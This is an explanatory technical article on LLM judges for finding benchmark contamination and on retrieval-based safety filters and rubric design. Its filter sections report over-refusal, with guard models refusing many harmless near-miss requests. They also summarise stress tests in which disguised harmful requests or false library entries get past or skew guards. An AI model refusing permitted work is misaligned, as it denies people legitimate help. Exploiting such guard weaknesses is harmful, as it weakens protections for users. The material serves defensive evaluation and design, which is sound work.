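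### A search of 350 million texts

The most thorough study of this kind is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Ari Spiesberger and colleagues. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish both the model and its data. They embedded all of the fine-tuning data and a 1 percent sample of the main training data that preserved each source's share. For each test question, they searched about 350 million texts, each between 50 and 2,048 tokens long. Their embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, ranked second on a leading public comparison of embedding models.

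They used four benchmarks as reference sets, and for two of them the search alone was enough to tell whether the training data contained matches. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the highest similarities were around 0.40, and they found no matches when they read the closest texts. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the fine-tuning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles.

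The other two benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners) and CodeForces (programming contest problems), needed a judge. The researchers divided the corpus into five datasets. For each problem and dataset, they took the 0.1 percent of texts most similar to the problem and gave the judge either the top 100 or a random 100 of them. The top 100 are better for checking whether a problem has any match, and the random 100 are better for estimating how common matches are.

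Standard string-matching methods each removed at most 6.5 percent of the matches that the search and judge found. Most developers rely on such methods. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine published model reports, and only one, for Google's Gemini 2.5, mentioned comparing texts by meaning. The 6.5 percent figure probably understates how well string matching works, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for shared 13-grams. The remaining matches would tend to be ones that string methods miss.

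### What the judge counted as a match

The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model. For each pair, it returned a verdict, a confidence score, its reasoning and a match type from a fixed list.

| Match type | Relation between the two problems | Counts as a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nearly identical wording | Yes |
| Equivalent | Same task in different words | Yes |
| Subset | The test problem is a special case or a part of the corpus problem | Yes |
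| Superset | The corpus problem covers only part of the test problem | No |
| Related (CodeForces only) | Shared technique, but the corpus problem doesn't cover the test problem | No |
| Unrelated | Different problems | No |

The rubric is directional because the researchers wanted to know whether the training data could have given the model the answer. One MBPP exercise asks whether two lists have at least one element in common. A corpus exercise asks for all the elements that two lists share. Anyone who can do the corpus exercise can do the MBPP exercise, so the pair is a "subset" match. If the two exercises swapped places, the pair would be a "superset" and wouldn't count as a match.

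Selected matches then went to a stronger judge. Its prompt contained both problems and the first judge's reasoning, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. It returned a true-or-false verdict, an explanation and a score from 0 to 1. Because both judges had to agree, this second check could remove false matches but could not recover matches that the first judge had rejected.

Showing the second judge the first judge's reasoning can help, because two contest problems can look entirely different and still have the same solution, and the first judge may have identified the connection. But a judge that reads an argument before deciding is more likely to repeat that argument's mistakes, so the two verdicts are not independent. The second prompt also sets a slightly different standard, which is whether the corpus problem provides significant insight into a major part of the test problem.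 This seems to admit some "superset" pairs that the first rubric excludes. A builder who copies this design could run the second judge on a sample without the reasoning and see how many verdicts change.

The results depend heavily on how broadly a match is defined. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed matches by form. Only 15.3 percent of the CodeForces matches were near-verbatim, and 9.9 percent were rewordings in the same language. In 63.2 percent, the problem statements differed but the same algorithm solved both. For MBPP, that share was 42.9 percent. One MBPP exercise asks for the greatest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the judge matched it to the well-known exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. A programmer can turn the first into the second by counting each 0 as +1 and each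 1 as −1. Some readers will see such a match as a leaked answer and others as ordinary learning, and the second group would discard most of the CodeForces matches.

### Similarity, depth and missed matches

In the judge's verdicts on 128,408 pairs, matches were more common at higher cosine similarity. Under 1 percent of pairs below a similarity of 0.35 were matches. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8, so the judge still rejected 15 to 40 percent of the closest pairs.

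The search depth needed varied between the benchmarks. For about 90 percent of MBPP exercises, the most similar text was a match. For CodeForces problems, a match ranked first only 28 percent of the time but appeared in the top 100 for 77.5 percent. Yang and colleagues had retrieved only the most similar text (k = 1) when they searched CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions, and found reworded copies of 21 HumanEval problems. The same setting would have missed more than 60 percent of the CodeForces problems that had a match in the top 100. Beginners' exercises appear online in many versions, so one of them is likely to rank first, while a contest problem may have only a few matches among thousands of similar problems.

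These figures count problems for which the search found at least one match, which is easier to achieve than high retrieval recall. If a problem has 30 matches and the search finds one, the problem counts as a success, but a developer cleaning the corpus would still have 29 texts to remove. Search depth would also have to increase for the full corpus. The study sampled 1 percent of the main training data, so a search of all of it would select its top 100 candidates from roughly 100 times as many texts.

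NVIDIA uses the same procedure in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) but retrieves fewer candidates, only the 20 most similar to each question. It drops any with a similarity below 0.75, has Claude Opus 4.6 judge the rest, and removes texts based on the judge's label and a severity rating. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, a cut-off of 0.75 would have discarded many matches before they reached the judge. But NVIDIA used a different embedding model, so 0.75 may not mean the same degree of similarity.

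### Checking the judge by hand

To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 219 pairs by hand (138 from CodeForces and 81 from MBPP) and ran the judge on each pair ten times. The table shows how often the judge gave pairs in each class a label that counts as a match. A perfect judge would score 100 percent in the first three rows and 0 percent in the others.

| Hand label | Accepted, CodeForces | Accepted, MBPP |
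|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% (one pair only) |
| Equivalent | 100% | 96.5% |
| Subset | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Superset | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | 0% | not used |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge caught at least 96 percent of plain equivalents and accepted at most 5.5 percent of any class of non-match. Most of its errors were in the "subset" class, where it missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs. The CodeForces figure is based on only 23 problems, of which the judge missed about 7, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 16 to 51 percent.

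The judge also confused labels on the same side of the match boundary, but those mistakes didn't change whether a pair counted as a match. It labelled 60.9 percent of the CodeForces equivalents "exact", and both labels count as a match. It labelled 39.1 percent of the supersets "related", and neither label counts as a match. A "subset" pair, however, lies at the boundary between match and non-match. The judge has to work out whether solving one problem would solve the other, and a small error in that reasoning reverses the result.

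The errors in this study are therefore mostly at the rubric's boundary classes, and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task. Its judge classified whether a chatbot had held its position under challenge, partly given way or completely given way. On 152 items that people had also labelled, most disagreements involved partial cases, and confusion between the two extremes was rare. On 30 items labelled by two people, the people agreed with each other (kappa 0.395) about as well as each agreed with the judge (0.405 to 0.469). Some boundary errors may therefore result more from an unclear definition than from a weak judge. Yang and colleagues found a similarly unclear case in GSM8K, where a training question and a test question could differ only in their names and numbers, and they left open whether to count such pairs as contamination.

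A single accuracy figure can hide these errors. Suppose a gold set (a fixed collection of carefully labelled items) has 90 equivalent pairs and 10 subset pairs. At the CodeForces rates, the judge's recall would be 97 percent on this set, but 85 percent on a set with 50 of each. A builder should therefore report errors for each class and label extra items near the boundary. In a harm filter, those might be texts that give some but not all steps of a dangerous procedure.

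Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the judge's errors make their contamination estimate too low, because missed subsets outnumber wrongly accepted supersets. This is convincing for CodeForces, where the judge accepted no related or unrelated pairs, but weaker for MBPP. Of every 100 MBPP pairs in the most similar 0.1 percent, about 60 were not matches. Accepting 4.5 percent of those would add about three false matches, roughly the number of true matches the judge would miss among the other 40. The second pass may remove some of these false matches.

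The judge's false positive rate probably also depends on how similar the pairs are. It accepted under 1 percent of pairs with a similarity below 0.35, so its false positive rate there was at most about 1 percent. A rate measured on close pairs will overstate the errors on distant ones, and the 2023 test, which used random pairs, will understate the errors on near misses.

The judge's labels were fairly stable across the ten runs, even at a temperature of 1.0, which lets its output vary from run to run. *Fleiss's kappa*, the version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP. Here it measures only how well the judge agreed with itself, so a high value doesn't mean the labels were right. For example, the judge almost always mislabeled the one "exact" MBPP pair as "equivalent".

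### Do matches affect a model more than near misses?

Using a judge is worth the compute only if the difference between matches and merely similar texts matters. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on different kinds of text and measuring its benchmark scores. Olmo 3 initially scored 66 percent on MuSR. After training on reworded versions of half the mysteries, it scored 86 to 88 percent on the other half. After training on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR, none of which were matches, it scored 65 to 69 percent.

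The other benchmarks gave weaker results. On MBPP, reworded exercises raised the score on unseen exercises by 7.2 percentage points and similar non-matches raised it by 2.4, but each score had a standard error of about 3.4 points. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and similar non-matches reduced accuracy from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. The researchers also used language models to write the reworded versions instead of taking matches from the corpus. The experiment supports distinguishing matches from similar non-matches, but it doesn't test whether the judge does so correctly.

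They also tried to reproduce a realistic amount of contamination. About 40 percent of the MBPP pairs in the most similar 0.1 percent of texts were matches, or about 4 matches per 10,000 texts for each exercise. They added reworded MuSR mysteries to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate for each mystery. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 62.4 percent on mysteries it had not seen in any form, compared with 51.0 percent for a model trained on clean data. Part of that gap arose because the clean model's score had fallen from 57.4 percent halfway through training. Two Qwen models showed gaps of 9.9 and 11.4 points.

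The estimated rate should be treated with some caution. Across 350 million texts, a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean 140,000 matches for a single exercise, whereas the study reports tens to about a hundred. The judge evaluated only a few hundred pairs per exercise, so it couldn't have found them all. Still, the number of matches found can differ from the estimated number present by a factor of a thousand, so anyone who publishes a figure from such a search should state which one it is.

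### Training a smaller model on the judge's verdicts

Once a judge has labelled thousands of pairs, a builder can train a smaller model to imitate it. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for CodeForces and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for MBPP. They trained each model on about 13,000 pairs, of which 9 percent were matches, and tested it on held-out pairs, of which 25 percent were matches. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the test results.

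| | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 512 | 560 |
| Precision | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Recall | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Precision if only 1% of pairs are matches | 52% | 56% |

The high precision depends on the share of test pairs that are matches. Each classifier made only three false positives, but if matches made up 1 percent of pairs instead of 25 percent, nearly half its flags would be wrong. The false positive rates are also uncertain because they are based on so few errors.

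The classifiers also learn the judge's mistakes. Recall in this table is the share of the judge's matches that the classifier finds. If the judge labels a "subset" pair a non-match, the classifier learns that label, and repeating the error counts as correct in the test. For CodeForces, the judge finds 69.6 percent of subsets and the classifier finds 83.6 percent of the judge's matches, so the classifier would catch about 58 percent of subsets if its recall is the same for every class. Correcting boundary labels by hand before training may therefore improve the classifier more than adding thousands of easy pairs.

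Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that researchers release a small open model of this kind, so that developers can use it instead of a similarity threshold to filter a corpus. It could also serve as a middle stage between the search and the judge. At the CodeForces rates, if 1 percent of pairs were matches, the classifier would flag about 1.6 percent of the pairs. The judge could then check only those pairs, but it would never receive the matches that the classifier had missed.

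## Checking an incoming text against a library of cases

A case lookup, which compares each incoming text with a library of stored cases, can work without a judge. In *RAR*, Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) had a language model write documents describing the intent behind harmful questions on 98 subtopics, and stored them alongside harmless documents. Their filter rejects a question if enough of its nearest neighbours are harmful documents, or if harmful documents rank high enough among those neighbours. It blocked 88.8 percent of harmful test questions, but also 27 percent of harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying only on its own training, refused 69.4 percent of the harmful questions and 6.7 percent of the harmless ones. The filter's figures probably overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its cut-offs after looking at the test questions.

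In another test, Claude checked the questions that the filter had allowed. This raised the share of harmful questions blocked to 90.8 percent, but it also raised the share of harmless ones refused to 28.1 percent. A model that sees only allowed questions can only add refusals. To correct the search's false alarms, a model has to see the texts that the search flagged and be able to clear them.

### A library of labelled examples

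*Class-RAG*, a 2024 system from Meta, gives the judge both safe and unsafe examples. Its library holds 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts for image generators. For each topic, the researchers sorted the safe training prompts into seven clusters, did the same with the unsafe ones, and stored the prompt at the centre of every cluster. A larger language model then wrote a short explanation of each prompt's label.

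For each incoming text, the search returns the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with their labels and explanations. The judge is a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned to use such examples. In training, it learned to give its verdict first and then cite the examples that supported it. In use, it stops after the first word, which saves time but means it doesn't write out its reasoning. The filter uses the probability the judge assigns to "unsafe" as its score.

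Retrieving a fixed number of examples with each label ensures that the judge sees both safe and unsafe ones. An ordinary top-4 search on the pesticide storage guide might return four poisoning requests and nothing harmless. But when the number per label is fixed, the count of unsafe neighbours carries no information. Even a search on a bread recipe returns two unsafe examples, which the judge has to recognise as unrelated.

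The researchers tested whether new examples could adapt the filter to a different dataset, I2P++, without retraining. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Examples added to the library | Score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 |
| 212 | 0.548 |
| 425 | 0.634 |
| 850 | 0.685 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 |

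The first 212 examples produced more than half of the total gain, so even a small team could label enough to make a difference. But the added examples came from the validation portions of I2P++ and a second test dataset, so many of them closely matched the test material. The judge could also have improved partly by learning which style of text was safe, because the safe texts in I2P++ are photo captions and the unsafe ones are prompts for image generators. The result is good evidence that a builder can adapt a filter with labelled examples of its own traffic, but weaker evidence that the filter would recognise a new harm from a few cases.

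The judge scored 0.377 on I2P++ when it received no examples, so the original library lowered its score. The same happened on the second dataset, where the judge scored 0.959 without examples, 0.917 with the original library and 0.985 with the additions. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu and Peng (2026) found that even correctly labelled examples could reduce accuracy in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and maths word problems, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. A builder should therefore test the judge without examples, and consider withholding examples that fall below a minimum similarity.

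Once the library suited the dataset, the judge needed few examples per text. It scored 0.795 with two examples, about the same with four, and 0.839 with eight.

### Does the judge copy its neighbours?

*Class-RAG* also describes a test with every label in the original library reversed and the explanations removed, since they would have contradicted the new labels. The judge then reclassified texts that it had previously classified almost perfectly. It changed 99.49 percent of its verdicts on safe texts to "unsafe", but only 12.29 percent of its verdicts on unsafe texts to "safe". With the reversed library, the filter flagged about 93 percent of all the texts.

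The judge followed the library when it pointed towards "unsafe" and mostly disregarded it when it pointed towards "safe". It was therefore neither just copying labels, which would have changed nearly all its verdicts in both groups, nor ignoring the library, which would have changed none. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which left the model with its own knowledge of harmful content. The results also fit a simpler description, in which the judge flags a text if either its content or a close neighbour's label suggests harm.

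A harmless text stored as unsafe may therefore cause false positives on everything that resembles it, while a harmful text stored as safe should do less damage. However, the test reversed all the labels at once, and a single wrong label among four examples would probably have a smaller effect. The test also doesn't show how well safe examples keep near misses from being flagged, because its "safe" labels were on harmful texts, whereas a near miss labelled "safe" would be labelled correctly.

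Mistakes of the more damaging kind are easy to find in the published material. One entry labeled unsafe describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel, with the explanation that surgery may glorify self-harm. A nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's confident hand is labeled safe. A training example then teaches the judge to label a third version of the sentence unsafe, citing the first. Another entry has an error message instead of an explanation. People should read at least a sample of any library that a model has helped to write.

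The judge needs to copy the labels of retrieved cases to some extent, because adding a case changes nothing unless the judge follows it. How much a model copies depends partly on how similar the examples are to the input. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that giving ordinary examples random labels reduced performance only marginally. But *Z-ICL* (2022) found that labels matter more when the examples are close to the input, and that models tend to copy the label of a very similar example whether it is right or wrong. A similarity search selects such examples, so a builder can't rely on the judge to ignore wrong labels.

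*Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models fine-tuned with similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models fine-tuned with contrasting examples. A builder can check for copying by reversing the label of one retrieved example and counting how many verdicts change. The builder can also compare the judge's verdicts with and without the retrieved text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) investigates how robust guard models are to added retrieved text. The order of the examples may also affect the verdict, so these tests should keep it fixed.

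### Entries that say when to allow a request

A labelled example doesn't specify which of its features made it harmful. MEMBRANE, a guard built by Choi and colleagues, instead stores the conditions for blocking a request, paired with the conditions for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. Each entry also records the harm and the kind of help the request seeks.

One entry began with a task that told a software agent to find a PhD student's website and send the student an email calling their work worthless. The harmless counterpart involved the same steps but asked for an email of encouragement. From this pair, a language model wrote the entry, which blocks personal attacks that use details from websites and allows compliments and encouragement.

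MEMBRANE learned from 80 such pairs for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests to chatbots, and 32 pairs for AgentHarm, a similar collection for agents that use software tools. After each pair, a language model decides whether to create, revise or delete an entry, or leave the library unchanged. Ordinary code then rejects duplicates and badly formed entries, and limits the library to 200 entries.

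The allowing conditions can be very narrow. In two of the four entries published in full, they only repeat the harmless request. An entry about selling elephant ivory, for example, allows requests for places to photograph elephants legally. It does not cover a journalist who asks how the ivory trade works, which is a much more likely near miss.

For each message, the search retrieves up to 15 entries, and a language model checks their relevance, marking each one APPLIES, MAYBE or DOES_NOT_APPLY. This judgement is narrower than topical relevance. Under the model's instructions, shared names, dates or addresses are not enough for APPLIES, and it should choose MAYBE when the evidence is incomplete. The guard model that gives the verdict normally receives only the entries marked APPLIES or MAYBE.

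However, if no entry receives APPLIES, the guard still gets the five nearest entries, with their marks attached. Many everyday messages will match nothing in the library, and for these the check labels the irrelevant entries without removing them.

Choi and colleagues measured each part's contribution by building up the system one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version admitted and the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

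| Version | HarmBench: harmful admitted | HarmBench: harmless refused | AgentHarm: harmful admitted | AgentHarm: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with no library | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Past messages with verdicts | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| Structured entries, blocking side only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Allowing conditions added | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Learning from pairs added | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
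| Relevance check added | 11.2 | 3.9 | 21.7 | 14.0 |

Using past messages with their verdicts, the closest equivalent here to a library of labelled examples, slightly reduced both missed harm and false refusals. Entries that listed only conditions for blocking caught far more harm but refused many more harmless requests. Adding a field for conditions that allow a request barely helped until the system had harmless counterparts to the harmful cases to fill it with. The harmless half of each pair therefore reduces false refusals, and a builder who collects only harmful cases can expect the library to block too many harmless requests.

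### What the relevance check adds

The researchers summarised performance with an unusual version of F1, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests allowed. In a second experiment, they removed one part of the complete system at a time.

| Part removed | F1 on HarmBench | F1 on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 82.2 |
| Relevance check | 91.7 | 78.6 |
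| Blocking and allowing conditions | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Learning from pairs | 86.0 | 70.7 |

Learning from pairs mattered most by a wide margin. The relevance check made a smaller difference, and on HarmBench it didn't improve precision as intended. Removing it there lowered false refusals slightly, from 3.5 to 2.6 percent, but raised the share of harmful requests admitted from 9.1 to 12.7 percent. On AgentHarm, removing it raised both kinds of error.

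The benefit is also uncertain. In the step-by-step experiment, which used a later version of the system, the check raised F1 by only 1.0 point on HarmBench and 0.1 points on AgentHarm.

The check accounts for 64 percent of the language models' input tokens and 84 percent of their output tokens. On HarmBench, the system took an average of 12.9 seconds per message with the check and 2.3 seconds without it. On AgentHarm, the times were 14.6 and 2.4 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but a builder screening live messages should probably start without the check and add it only if it clearly improves results on their own traffic. The added delay matters much less when the filter reviews stored conversations overnight.

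This version of F1 also does not measure precision when harm is rare. Suppose 1 percent of messages are harmful, and the filter performs as the complete system did on HarmBench, admitting 9.1 percent of harmful requests and refusing 3.5 percent of harmless ones. Then only about 21 percent of its refusals would be correct.

### False refusals and missed harm

The results behind those averages vary widely by type of request. Choi and colleagues tested six ways of disguising harmful requests. On HarmBench, the complete system admitted 0 to 22.3 percent of the disguised requests, depending on the disguise, and refused 2.9 to 6.1 percent of harmless requests. On AgentHarm, it refused 7.4 to 14.0 percent of harmless tasks. It admitted 0.9 percent of harmful tasks with the disguise it handled best, and 42.8, 44.3 and 53.2 percent with the three it handled worst. The other guards that admitted fewer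 of those tasks refused more than half of the harmless ones.

The false refusal rates on HarmBench are low because the harmless requests were easy to classify. HarmBench has no harmless requests, so the researchers had a language model write them. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample of 100 looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.23, so most were ordinary requests that didn't closely resemble harmful ones.

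Two collections by other researchers provide a harder test. The library reduced false refusals from 16.0 to 9.1 percent on XSTest and from 56.9 to 33.5 percent on OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The guard continued to block about 90 percent of plainly harmful prompts, so it had not simply become more permissive. Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned classifier with no library, refused only 18.7 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, but it also blocked fewer plainly harmful prompts (82.0 percent).

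The results also depend on the model that reads the library. The main tests used Qwen3-8B. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the system admitted fewer harmful agent tasks but refused 35 to 48 percent of harmless ones. A builder who replaces the model should repeat the tests, even if the library and instructions stay the same.

### Updating the library

Builders can update a library without retraining the judge, just as they can a rubric. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines retrieved examples with added reasoning and can enforce a policy against a new kind of violation within days. Unlike in Fuxman and colleagues' clustering system, the retrieved cases inform the model's verdict on an ad. *Class-RAG* estimates that a change to its library takes effect in minutes to hours, so Google may spend much of those days collecting and testing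 examples.

Choi and colleagues simulated such updates by withholding one type of disguise, then letting the system learn from each new case after deciding on it. On the hardest AgentHarm type, the share of harmful tasks the system admitted fell from 73.9 to 34.5 percent, while false refusals rose from 5.1 to 17.0 percent. F1 improved clearly in 11 of 12 tests, but false refusals also rose in 11. Every harmful case in these tests came with a harmless counterpart. Real traffic won't include these counterparts, so the builder would have to find or write them.

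Fine-tuning on the same kind of material made the model refuse many more near misses. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the cases for five of the disguises, it refused 94.1 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 33.5 percent for the version with a library. A new library entry affects only the messages that retrieve it, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model responds to any message.

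Even so, an edit can affect categories it wasn't meant to change. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, built a hate speech filter that retrieves passages from a written policy instead of past cases. They removed one group at a time from the policy's list of protected groups. When they removed furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), the filter correctly allowed 99 percent of the texts about furries. But its detection of attacks on Trump voters, who were still on the list, fell from 94 to 86 percent. Removing homeless people from the list instead lowered it to 85 percent. The researchers suspect that overlapping terms in the policy caused these drops. After any edit, a builder should therefore retest the categories that were supposed to stay the same.

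Bad entries are another risk of a library that is easy to change. Choi and colleagues added false entries to MEMBRANE's library, up to 20 percent of the total. Entries that presented harmless requests as harmful raised false refusals from 10.8 percent to as much as 32.1 percent. Entries that presented harmful requests as harmless raised the share of harmful requests admitted only from 2.1 percent to at most 2.5 percent. The reversed-label test showed the same imbalance with a different model and a different kind of entry. The relevance check removed fewer than half of the false entries that the search retrieved. Giving unreviewed entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search worked much better, returning false refusals to about their original level.

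### Cases that the model writes itself

*CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) uses retrieval only to train the judge. For each training text, the method finds the 32 most similar labelled examples, and a large reasoning model explains the verdict by comparing the text with them. If the explanation leads to the wrong label, the model tries again. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on the explanations, then train it to prefer explanations written with the retrieved cases over those written without them. When the finished judge receives a new text, it writes its own comparison cases before deciding, without searching a library.

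Wu and colleagues argue that a fixed library often lacks a good comparison. In one harmless comment from their tests, the writer asked why someone had mentioned that a roommate came from Inner Mongolia. The search retrieved openly insulting remarks about people from another region, which could lead a judge to flag the comment. Their method, CARO, instead generated similar questions about other provinces, such as "Isn't it from Jiangxi?", and judged the comment harmless.

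On a set of Chinese moderation data, CARO's average F1 was 89.2, compared with 75.5 for Class-RAG and 64.3 for the original Qwen model. However, fine-tuning Qwen on the labels alone, without explanations, gave 84.2. Ordinary training on labelled data can thus account for about 20 of the 24.9 points that CARO gained over the original model, leaving only 5 for the comparisons. This is further evidence for training a classifier when labels are plentiful.

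*CHAIRO* (2026) takes a similar approach, but also derives a general rule from the comparison cases and trains the model to reason with it. In CARO, writing the comparisons adds an average of 333 tokens to each verdict, and the researchers warn that the model may invent misleading ones. When a verdict seems wrong, a human reviewer has no stored case to look up, and correcting the mistake means retraining the model, whereas the builder of a case library could edit the entry.

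## Writing the rubric

The rubric should test whether a candidate meets a stated condition, such as seeking help to poison someone. Testing whether the candidate is related to a known harmful case only repeats the similarity search.

### Relevance and applicability

In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) measured the difference between these questions on a task unrelated to safety. They collected 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had reported for breaking the site's neutrality policy, and had a language model rewrite each one. Their method, Task-Aligned Retrieval, splits the policy into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. A judge decides separately for each rule whether the sentence meets that rule's condition. The rewriting model then receives only the actions of the rules that apply.

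| What the rewriting model received | Violations fixed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 32.7% |
| The 20 most similar passages of the policy | 60.8% |
| All the rules | 63.5% |
| Rules that a judge considered relevant | 63.6% |
| Rules whose conditions the sentence met | 68.2% |

The last two rows both used a language-model judge, so the judge alone doesn't explain the gain. The judge accepted an average of 34 rules per sentence when asked about relevance and 22 when asked about the condition. The two rows differ by only five sentences, which is weak evidence by itself. But in a second test with a different rewriting model, selecting rules by condition fixed 64.5 percent of violations, compared with 54.2 percent when selecting from the same rules by similarity.

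The benefit was much smaller for rules about Python coding style, where the code often resembles the rule that applies to it. Safety filtering is probably closer to the neutrality task, because near misses are similar to harmful cases without meeting the same conditions.

One step of the method replaces vague conditions with ones that a judge can check. For example, "the text is biased" becomes a check for whether the sentence makes an evaluative claim in the author's own voice without attributing it to anyone. Without this step, the judge accepted 28 rules per sentence and the share of violations fixed fell to 63.6 percent.

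Sun and colleagues also hide each rule's action from the judge. They say an appealing action makes the judge more likely to accept a rule whose condition isn't met. Someone building a safety classifier can likewise leave the consequences of a flag out of the rubric.

Task-Aligned Retrieval uses a judge to check every rule against every sentence, with no similarity search beforehand. In a two-stage filter, a rule that shares few words with the text may never reach the judge. A builder with a short policy may do better to put the whole policy in the rubric and use the search only to select texts.

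### Separating topic from intent

The next choice is how to define each verdict. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) divides web pages into three classes for each of five kinds of harm. *Safe* pages have nothing to do with the harm, *Topical* pages discuss it without promoting it, and *Toxic* pages promote it or help someone do it. Under illegal activities, a tutorial on ethical hacking is Topical and a detailed guide to financial fraud is Toxic. The pesticide storage guide would be Topical.

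A filter with only two classes has to put Topical pages in one of them. Topical pages made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent of the web collections in the study, compared with 2.1 to 4.1 percent for Toxic pages. A training-data filter that confused Topical pages with Toxic ones could therefore delete more useful pages than harmful ones.

Two experts labelled 491 pages to test a prompt based on these classes. With GPT-4o as the judge, precision was 87 percent and recall 79 percent on the Toxic class, compared with 73 percent and 61 percent on hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower figures to pages that report a hateful statement or violent incident without endorsing it. Such a page can repeat every offensive word of its source, so a rubric needs rules for quotations and news reports.

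The same prompt worked badly on other models. Recall on the Toxic class fell to 55 percent with Gemini 2 Flash and 23 percent with Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. All these models are now old, but a builder who changes the judge should still expect to revise the rubric.

A definition based on intent is also hard to apply because the judge can't see what the writer intends. A farming student and a poisoner might type the same question. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem when writing policies to train a moderation model by leaving out any criterion that would require the model to infer an author's intentions or check whether a claim was true. A builder can still separate topic from intent by listing signs of intent that appear in the text, such as a named victim or a request to hide the poison.

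### Exclusions, boundary cases and examples

In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), Willner and Chakrabarti recommend that each category list what it excludes before what it includes. Most texts don't belong to any given harmful category, and the exclusions show the judge where the category ends. They also recommend defining each important term once and using it consistently. If a hate speech policy doesn't list the protected groups, for example, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group.

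They compare a policy to a series of sieves, where a text stops at the first category it fits. They therefore put common categories first, which usually means allowed content, but move a category up if missing it would be especially harmful. This exception is important for a safety filter. If a storage guide ends with a paragraph on poisoning someone unnoticed, a judge that stops at "safety guide" will miss that paragraph. The rubric should state which verdict takes priority when a text fits two.

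This advice comes from experience running moderation teams at OpenAI and Facebook, and the article gives no measurements. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives similar advice. It recommends a rubric with four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria and examples) and warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the judge to decide when a rule applies.

Rubric writers rarely think of every boundary case in advance. Chakrabarti and colleagues found such cases by having a language model reword their policy without changing its meaning, then labelling the same texts under both versions. People read the texts that had received different labels and revised the policy to settle them. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

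This method saves a lot of reading, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, so a builder who uses it should also check a sample of the texts on which the versions agree.

The remaining boundary cases can be used as examples in the rubric. OpenAI suggests four to six short examples, with some on each side of the boundary. In the contamination searches, judges made most of their errors on boundary cases, so these should be more useful as examples than obvious cases.

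The benefit of examples varies. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, added five hand-picked examples to prompts for two Google models. Accuracy rose by 5 percentage points for violent extremism on the smaller model but fell by 1 point for harassment on the larger one. Wrong labels can lower accuracy more. When the examples were the stored comments nearest to each text, reversing one of the five labels reduced the larger model's accuracy on election misinformation from 98.2 to 94.0 percent.

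### Yes or no, named classes or a score

A yes-or-no verdict is the easiest to act on and measure. Named classes also record why the judge flagged a text, which helps a builder find the part of the rubric that causes errors. The filter can still reduce the classes to two outcomes, for instance by blocking Toxic texts and allowing the rest.

A numeric score lets the builder move the threshold later without rewriting the rubric, but the scale affects the scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the models agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. In a larger test without people, the models' scores were consistent across the three scales for toxic language but not for the quality of open-ended writing. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable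 default, though only 25 of the 150 items in the first test concerned toxic language.

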